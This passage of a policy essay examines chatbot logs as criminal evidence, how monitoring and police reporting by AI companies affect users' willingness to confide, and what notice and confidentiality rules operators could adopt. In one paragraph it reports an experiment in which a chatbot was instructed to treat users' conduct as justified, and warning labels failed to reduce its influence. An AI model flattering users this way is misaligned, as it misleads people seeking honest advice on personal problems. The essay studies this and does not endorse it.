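A prompt is stronger evidence when it contains something an innocent person could hardly have guessed. Suppose police find a body wrapped in a green shower curtain and do not tell the press. In a log from before the discovery, someone asked ChatGPT how to remove the fibres of a green shower curtain from a car boot. If one guilty person in ten would type this but only one innocent person in 100,000 would, the likelihood ratio is 10,000. The evidence is strong because innocent people would almost never type this, even though most guilty people would not either.

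To preserve this advantage, police should write down which details they are withholding before they read the log, so that nobody can later decide that a vague prompt matches. They also have to check for leaks and for people who saw the scene by chance. In the shower curtain case, a relative who had found the body and panicked might know as much as the killer.

How police found the account also matters. If they already suspected the victim's business partner for other reasons, a match in his log would be close to decisive. If they instead searched a million accounts for the phrase, then at the same rate they should expect about ten innocent people to match, and would need other evidence to identify the killer.

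None of the reported prompts in the Palisades case contained such a detail. The question about cigarettes was about a possible cause of the fire that investigators later rejected.

### Logs that help the accused or the victim

A chat log can also support an innocent explanation, particularly if the person gave it before having any reason to lie. If the user in the earlier example had told ChatGPT in March that a doctor had stopped their zopiclone before a blood test, a prosecutor who found the question about blood tests in June would struggle to call the explanation an invention. If the user first gave that explanation in a police interview, it would deserve less weight, though it could still be true.

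Timestamps can also help the accused. A long exchange in which someone answers ChatGPT's questions every minute from a home computer suggests that a person was sitting there. But someone else or an AI agent might have sent the messages, so the accused would still need other evidence, such as testimony from a neighbour who saw them at home.

Sometimes the useful log is the victim's. Aurora Tila, a 13-year-old from Piacenza in Italy, died in October 2024 after falling from a building. Prosecutors accused her 15-year-old former boyfriend of pushing her. He denied it, but a juvenile court convicted him and sentenced him to 17 years. Before her death, Aurora had asked ChatGPT for advice about the relationship. A child may tell a chatbot about a frightening boyfriend before she is ready to tell her parents, and if she dies, the log may contain evidence she can no longer give.

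Messages like hers need the same care as a defendant's. They can show that a girl was afraid or wanted to leave, which makes some accounts of her death more likely than others, but they cannot show what happened at the moment she fell. If ChatGPT had called the relationship "toxic", that label would rest only on one side's description. A defence lawyer could also pick out sad messages from the same log to argue that she had jumped, and the selection problem would then harm the victim's case.

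In an American court, a victim's messages would face a hearsay objection that a defendant's own messages would not. The exception for a present state of mind would probably admit "I'm scared of him", but not "he hit me yesterday" as proof of the assault. The second message may be more important, and to use it prosecutors would have to find another exception, or else rely on a witness who saw a bruise.

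### Questions for a judge or juror

The order matters, because a reader who starts with the most shocking prompt will tend to interpret everything else in its light.

1. What is in dispute? If the accused denies the act, evidence of anger adds little. If the accused admits the act but denies knowing the danger, an earlier question about that danger may be central.
2. What does the other evidence prove without the log? Decide this before reading any prompts.
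3. Who typed the prompt, and exactly when? An hour's error can turn a question after the crime into one before it.
4. What came before and after it in the conversation? Read the chatbot's replies too.
5. How many prompts did investigators search, and did they choose the period and the search terms before they started reading?
6. How often would innocent people in the same situation type something similar? For a question about blame beside a fire, the right comparison is with other people who have just reported one.
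7. Has anyone checked the innocent explanation, for example by looking for the novel, the prescription or the worried relative?
8. Does the prompt contain a correct detail that the person could have learned only by taking part?
9. How far should the log change the answer to the second question? If the other evidence leaves real doubt about whether the accused committed the act, a prompt that shows only a mood should not remove it.

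## What recording and reporting do to users' trust

Jonathan Rinderknecht used ChatGPT as a diary, according to the agent who read his logs. The Florida woman whom Anthropic reported to the police said she used Claude the same way. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the woman apparently did not know the company's employees could read her chats. Other users who hear of such cases may ask chatbots less, leave things out, or move to a product they think nobody monitors.

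The harm from a loss of trust depends on which users stop confiding in the chatbot. Suppose 100 users are planning violence and 80 of them would mention it in a chat they believed was private. If reporting stops half of the plans the company hears about, it prevents 40 attacks. If news of the policy cuts the number who mention a plan to 50, reporting prevents 25. A chatbot that reported nobody but talked one in ten of the 80 out of violence would prevent eight. Reporting would therefore prevent more attacks as long as more than 16 planners still mentioned their plans.

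Most of the harm probably falls on people the example leaves out, because many more people have violent or suicidal thoughts than act on them. Someone frightened by their own anger may need to talk about it and have no one else to tell. A careful attacker loses little, since they can run a model on their own computer or say the question is for a novel.

### What Wikipedia readers did in 2013

The best-known evidence on this kind of silence predates chatbots. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney tested whether people then read fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects that might look suspicious, such as terrorist groups and their techniques.

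The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) explains the method, interrupted time series analysis. Penney fitted one trend line to the articles' traffic before June 2013 and another afterwards, then measured the gap between the two lines in June 2013. Views fell immediately by more than 30%. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where Penney was a fellow, adds that traffic fell further for topics that survey respondents had rated especially sensitive.

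A sudden drop can have other causes. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, making the later fall look steeper. Readers were also moving from computers to phones, and The Signpost notes that Wikipedia's combined figures for both go back only to 2015. But that gradual move would not cause a sharp break in one month, and it should have affected other articles too. The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* reports that views of articles about US security forces, presumably a safer subject, fell much less. It also mentions earlier research that found only a 5% drop in Google searches for sensitive terms.

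The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size. We also can't tell from page views who stopped reading, or whether they found the same information elsewhere. And we can't use either the 30% or the 5% to predict how chatbot users would react, because a curious student loses almost nothing by skipping an article about a terrorist group, while a person in distress may keep typing to a chatbot despite the risk.

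### What chatbot users say and do

People in distress who turn to chatbots often want to avoid the consequences of telling a human. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason for choosing AI over a person, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry anyone. About a fifth were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them had a husband with Alzheimer's disease and nobody to look after him if she was hospitalized.

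*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), an earlier survey of people who had used AI in a mental health crisis, found the same motives at lower rates. A third feared that others would judge them, and 26% did not want to be a burden.

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked people to rank six ways a chatbot could respond to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. Three of the responses offered crisis resources or a human, and the other three kept the conversation going. The researchers subtracted the average rank of the first group from that of the second, so a positive score, up to 3, means a preference for resources or a human. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year scored 1.30, those with such thoughts 0.54, and those with at least two signs of serious risk 0.07.

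So the people most likely to need outside help were the least keen on a chatbot that arranges it. Participants were stating a preference about an imagined conversation, and all of them had already chosen to confide in AI. The result doesn't show how many would have stopped confiding if the chatbot had begun reporting people.

*Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use chatbots when others might read their chats. It draws on a survey of 245 people in South Korea who shared accounts with relatives, friends, colleagues or strangers, and on interviews with 36. Users adjusted what they typed, and some opened separate accounts. Unwritten rules included not asking very private questions and deleting one's own sensitive chats. Some people preferred to share with strangers because it felt more anonymous. Users had reason to be cautious, since 30 of the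 36 interviewees admitted looking at other people's chats.

The study relies on people's own accounts of their behaviour, and the sample was not representative. Worrying about a husband reading over your shoulder is also different from worrying about an unknown reviewer at OpenAI. The reviewer may bother people less than the husband would if they mainly fear embarrassment, but should bother them more if they fear arrest.

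Researchers could directly test how recording and reporting affect trust by randomly assigning users to three groups, telling one nothing, another that staff may read their chats, and the third that staff may report threats to the police. They could then compare what each group disclosed, how often people quit, and whether those with the most serious problems reacted most strongly. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

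Lorry drivers have a similar complaint about driver-facing cameras. In 2023 the American Transportation Research Institute, a trucking industry body, reported that drivers who worked with these cameras gave them an average approval rating of about 2 out of 10. The rating measures attitudes rather than behaviour, and most drivers can't switch to another camera without changing jobs. Some may cover the lens, as Rodrigo Garcia's employer accused him of doing.

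Chatbot users can leave more easily, but many don't know about the risks that might make them want to. In DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a survey of nearly 2,000 American adults, only 25% realised that courts or the police could subpoena AI chats. Among those who used AI, 32% had told it something they had kept from people such as close friends or doctors. DuckDuckGo sells a private chatbot and benefits from public worry, but the 25% figure is plausible. If it is right, how much people confide today is weak evidence of how much they would confide if they understood the rules.

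### Whether people want AI companies to report users

Many people say they want AI companies to report dangerous users. OpenAI had decided not to refer the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account to the police before the shooting. The shooting prompted Canada's Angus Reid Institute to poll 4,005 adults on the question in March 2026 for *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026). Of those polled, 32% would legally require companies to report even "potentially illegal" use, 45% would require reports only if the use was illegal, and 9% opposed any requirement.

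Support for the widest duty varied from 17% of men under 35 to 46% of women aged 55 and over. A Toronto Metropolitan University survey of 1,700 Canadians the following month found that people under 45 used AI the most, with roughly 60–70% using it at least weekly. The age groups that use AI most therefore seem less supportive of broad reporting, although age could affect views about crime and policing for reasons unrelated to AI use.

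The poll question was also vague. It asked about users who discuss "illegal, or potentially illegal, topics", which could cover a planned shooting, a tax question or a crime novel. Someone who answered "yes" with Tumbler Ridge in mind may not want a company to report a teenager who asks about cannabis.

In a survey of subscribers to The Logic, a Canadian business publication, 77% of respondents supported requiring chatbot companies to report suspected imminent violence, but less than 1% "greatly" trusted big technology and social media companies to protect their personal information (El Shennawy, 2026, *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report*). The respondents chose to take part and don't represent Canadians as a whole. Still, their answers show that people can want a company to report threats without greatly trusting it with the chats it would have to read.

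OpenAI's failure to report clearly damaged its reputation, and its chief executive apologised. It is less clear that people stopped using AI. Two months after the shooting, Toronto Metropolitan University found that nearly half of Canadians were using AI tools at least weekly, and Angus Reid's *Canadians and AI* (2026), published the same month, described usage as rising. Scepticism was widespread, but it was not new. *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (Lavigne, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) reported a survey from late 2025 in which 79% of Canadians were already concerned about privacy violations by chatbots.

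These surveys show no sign of a general move away from AI, but none of them followed the same people before and after the shooting, and national figures would not show whether users moved from ChatGPT to a competitor. Use is also a poor measure of trust. F-Secure, a security company, surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain for *AI chatbots* (2026) and found that 84% of active users had at least two concerns about chatbots and kept using them every week. Continued use after a company reports someone is therefore equally poor evidence that users accept reporting.

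The two kinds of failure also affect different people. The families in Tumbler Ridge lost trust in OpenAI because it had not reported someone else's chats. A person who decides not to mention suicidal thoughts no longer trusts the company with their own chats. An operator can't measure that second kind of lost trust by asking the public whether it should report murderers.

### Whom an assistant serves

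People tend to assume that an assistant works for its user. Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* describes a man who asks his agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent recommends one that suits him, while a disloyal agent favours the manufacturer that pays its provider the highest commission.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) argues that the law should impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that build and run AI agents, especially in fields such as finance and healthcare. The duty can't fall on the software, which has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, and prevent it from steering users towards the company's own products at the users' expense. They would need the user's consent before the agent took certain high-stakes actions.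 They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use.

Read literally, the last rule would stop a company from sending a user's messages to the police without consent. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't discuss such reports. Their examples of forbidden uses are commercial, such as advertising and selling data, and they compare the duty of loyalty to the one lawyers owe their clients. Lawyers may break a confidence to save a life, so a sensible duty of loyalty for companies would have the same exception.

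The duty of loyalty would matter most when the operator's own interests are at stake. A company that sells a driver's braking history to insurers without real consent is plainly disloyal. A company that reports a harmless user because it fears being sued for staying silent is arguably disloyal too. A loyal operator would ask whether a report was needed to protect somebody, and would not count its own legal exposure as a reason to send one.

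Most companies' public rules let them report users for reasons other than physical safety. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) read 27 policy documents from six American AI companies. They judged OpenAI the only one that limits its referrals to risks to life or physical safety, though its general privacy policy also allows sharing data with governments to protect property. The other five mention property or rights alongside safety, or allow reports of crimes against the company. The companies may be more restrained in practice, but users can see only the documents.

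An operator's loyalty to its customers is much less help to the other people it records. A dashcam vendor's customer is the haulage company, so a loyal vendor might give the company everything it has on the driver. A pedestrian filmed by a robotaxi has no relationship with the operator. The proposal from Genasci Smith and colleagues is narrower still, since it applies only while an agent acts for a user with delegated authority. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that answers a question about poisons. Drivers, bystanders and most chatbot users need privacy and employment law, whatever duties the operator owes its paying customers.

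### What lawyers and therapists promise

Lawyers and therapists promise confidentiality with exceptions that vary. Cheon and colleagues compare several American rules with the companies' policies. The table adds the usual rule for lawyers.

| Who holds the confidence | Danger that permits or requires disclosure | Must it be imminent? | Must a victim be identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | May prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury | No | No |
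| Doctor or therapist under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law | May disclose a serious threat to health or safety | Yes | No |
| Psychotherapist under California's duty to protect | Must respond to a serious threat of violence that the patient has communicated | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's published rule | May report a credible risk of harm to others | Yes | Not stated |
| Anthropic's published rule | May report serious harm to a person or property | Not stated | Not stated |

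OpenAI's rule is close to the professional ones, and Anthropic's wording is broader. A larger difference is that a therapist normally explains the limits of confidentiality at the start. A company that wants users to treat its chatbot like a therapist should do the same.

The exceptions may do harm. The economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across American states and estimated in 2014 that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients had increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped talking, or therapists may have avoided patients who frightened them. The estimate is a reason not to assume that a stricter duty to report saves lives, but it isn't enough to condemn such laws, because Edwards could not observe what happened in therapy and homicide rates change for many reasons. Cheon and colleagues also cite research showing that fear of coercive intervention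 can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians.

They therefore recommend reporting only threats against others to the police, and directing people at risk of suicide to crisis support or emergency services. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement. A framework from New York University's Center on Tech Policy, summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 998 and 911*, similarly reserves police referrals for credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence that a human has reviewed. It suggests the American crisis line, 988, as a possible route to support.

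Displaying a crisis line's number may not achieve much. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support were no more likely than others to report contacting a professional. People whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of reporting contact with someone they trusted. The suggestion may not have caused the contact, since people with good friends may be more likely to receive and follow it. But an operator could test such suggestions without breaking anyone's confidence.

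American prosecutors generally can't use a patient's addiction treatment records against them without consent or a court order. Cheon and colleagues want similar controls on using a reported chat to punish someone for the chat itself, though police could still use it to prevent an attack. In the Florida case, prosecutors charged the woman with a felony, making a written threat. Some laws on threats assume that another person received the threat or could have seen it, and it is unclear whether words typed only to an AI qualify. People would have less reason to fear confiding in a chatbot if a report could lead to a police visit but not to a conviction for the words alone.

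### Telling users before, during and after

Companies owe users at least a notice before the chat, because users may not know that anyone else can read it. Of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues studied, only OpenAI says that humans decide whether to make a referral, and none explains which facts determine that decision. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI channel called AutoInvestigator, which alerts staff when a user's chats seem to be getting more frightening. Few users could have guessed from a privacy policy that OpenAI had such a channel.

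After a judge let prosecutors read Bradley Heppner's exchanges with Claude, American law firms began advising clients to be careful with chatbots, according to beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026). A suspect who can afford a lawyer may therefore learn to keep quiet, while a frightened teenager without one may not.

A useful notice would fit in three or four sentences: software checks chats for threats, staff may read flagged ones, they may tell the police if someone other than the user is in serious danger, and, if true, they don't call the police about suicidal thoughts. The notice might deter some people, but participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues rated openness about the limits of privacy second among seven qualities they wanted in a chatbot, ahead of practical guidance and warmth. Hiding the policy to keep users talking would exploit their ignorance.

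A label alone is unlikely to do much. In an experiment in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as justified. Warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot but didn't reduce its influence on them. A warning about reporting might likewise make users think less of the company without changing what they type. People who need help would then still ask for it, but the warning would have failed to protect users from incriminating themselves.

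Warnings may work better when they appear next to the words that caused them. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) tested a privacy panel inside a chatbot. Seven participants said the panel made them think more about privacy and take more care over what they submitted. One said that having to censor the data themselves showed how much was leaking. These statements come from a small group and concern the future, and the data were ordinary personal details such as those in an email.

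Telling users as soon as a system flags them for violence is harder, because an attacker could rephrase the message until the warning disappeared. When a chatbot asks a clarifying question, it could add that staff sometimes review such conversations, without revealing whether this one has been flagged.

There is much less reason for secrecy once the danger has passed. None of the six companies says whether it tells users that it has reported them. American patients can ask for a list of certain disclosures of their health records. Cheon and colleagues recommend telling users without waiting for them to ask, and companies should do so, after a delay if the police need one. Someone whom detectives quietly cleared could then learn that a file exists and ask the company to correct its own records.

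An unrecorded mode may help people speak. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), participants talked on two days to a chatbot that presented itself either as a companion who remembered them or as a new stranger each day. People were more comfortable opening up to the stranger, but only if the first conversation was about feelings. If it was about facts, they enjoyed the companion more. The experiment measured comfort, which may not match how much people would reveal about a crime.

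The chatbot in that experiment only described itself as forgetful, and real "temporary" modes can be similarly misleading. OpenAI had to keep even temporary chats while the court order in the *New York Times* case applied. If software still scans a temporary chat and staff can still report it, the company should say so on the same screen. A mode that records nothing would protect some wrongdoers. It would also leave innocent users without a record to point to, so people should be able to save their own copy.

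Short retention is a better default for most users, provided the operator keeps the records that any ban or report is based on. It saves users from having to find a setting or predict which conversation will matter.

A right to see and correct records helps only people who know there is something to look for. Kenn Dahl asked for his driving file after his insurance premium had gone up, but a chatbot user whom software has labelled "planning violence" may notice nothing. An operator could show such labels in the account settings once any investigation is over. Operators should usually correct a record by adding the user's explanation and removing any false label, without changing the original words. If users could rewrite those words, other users could no longer rely on the log to prove what they had typed.
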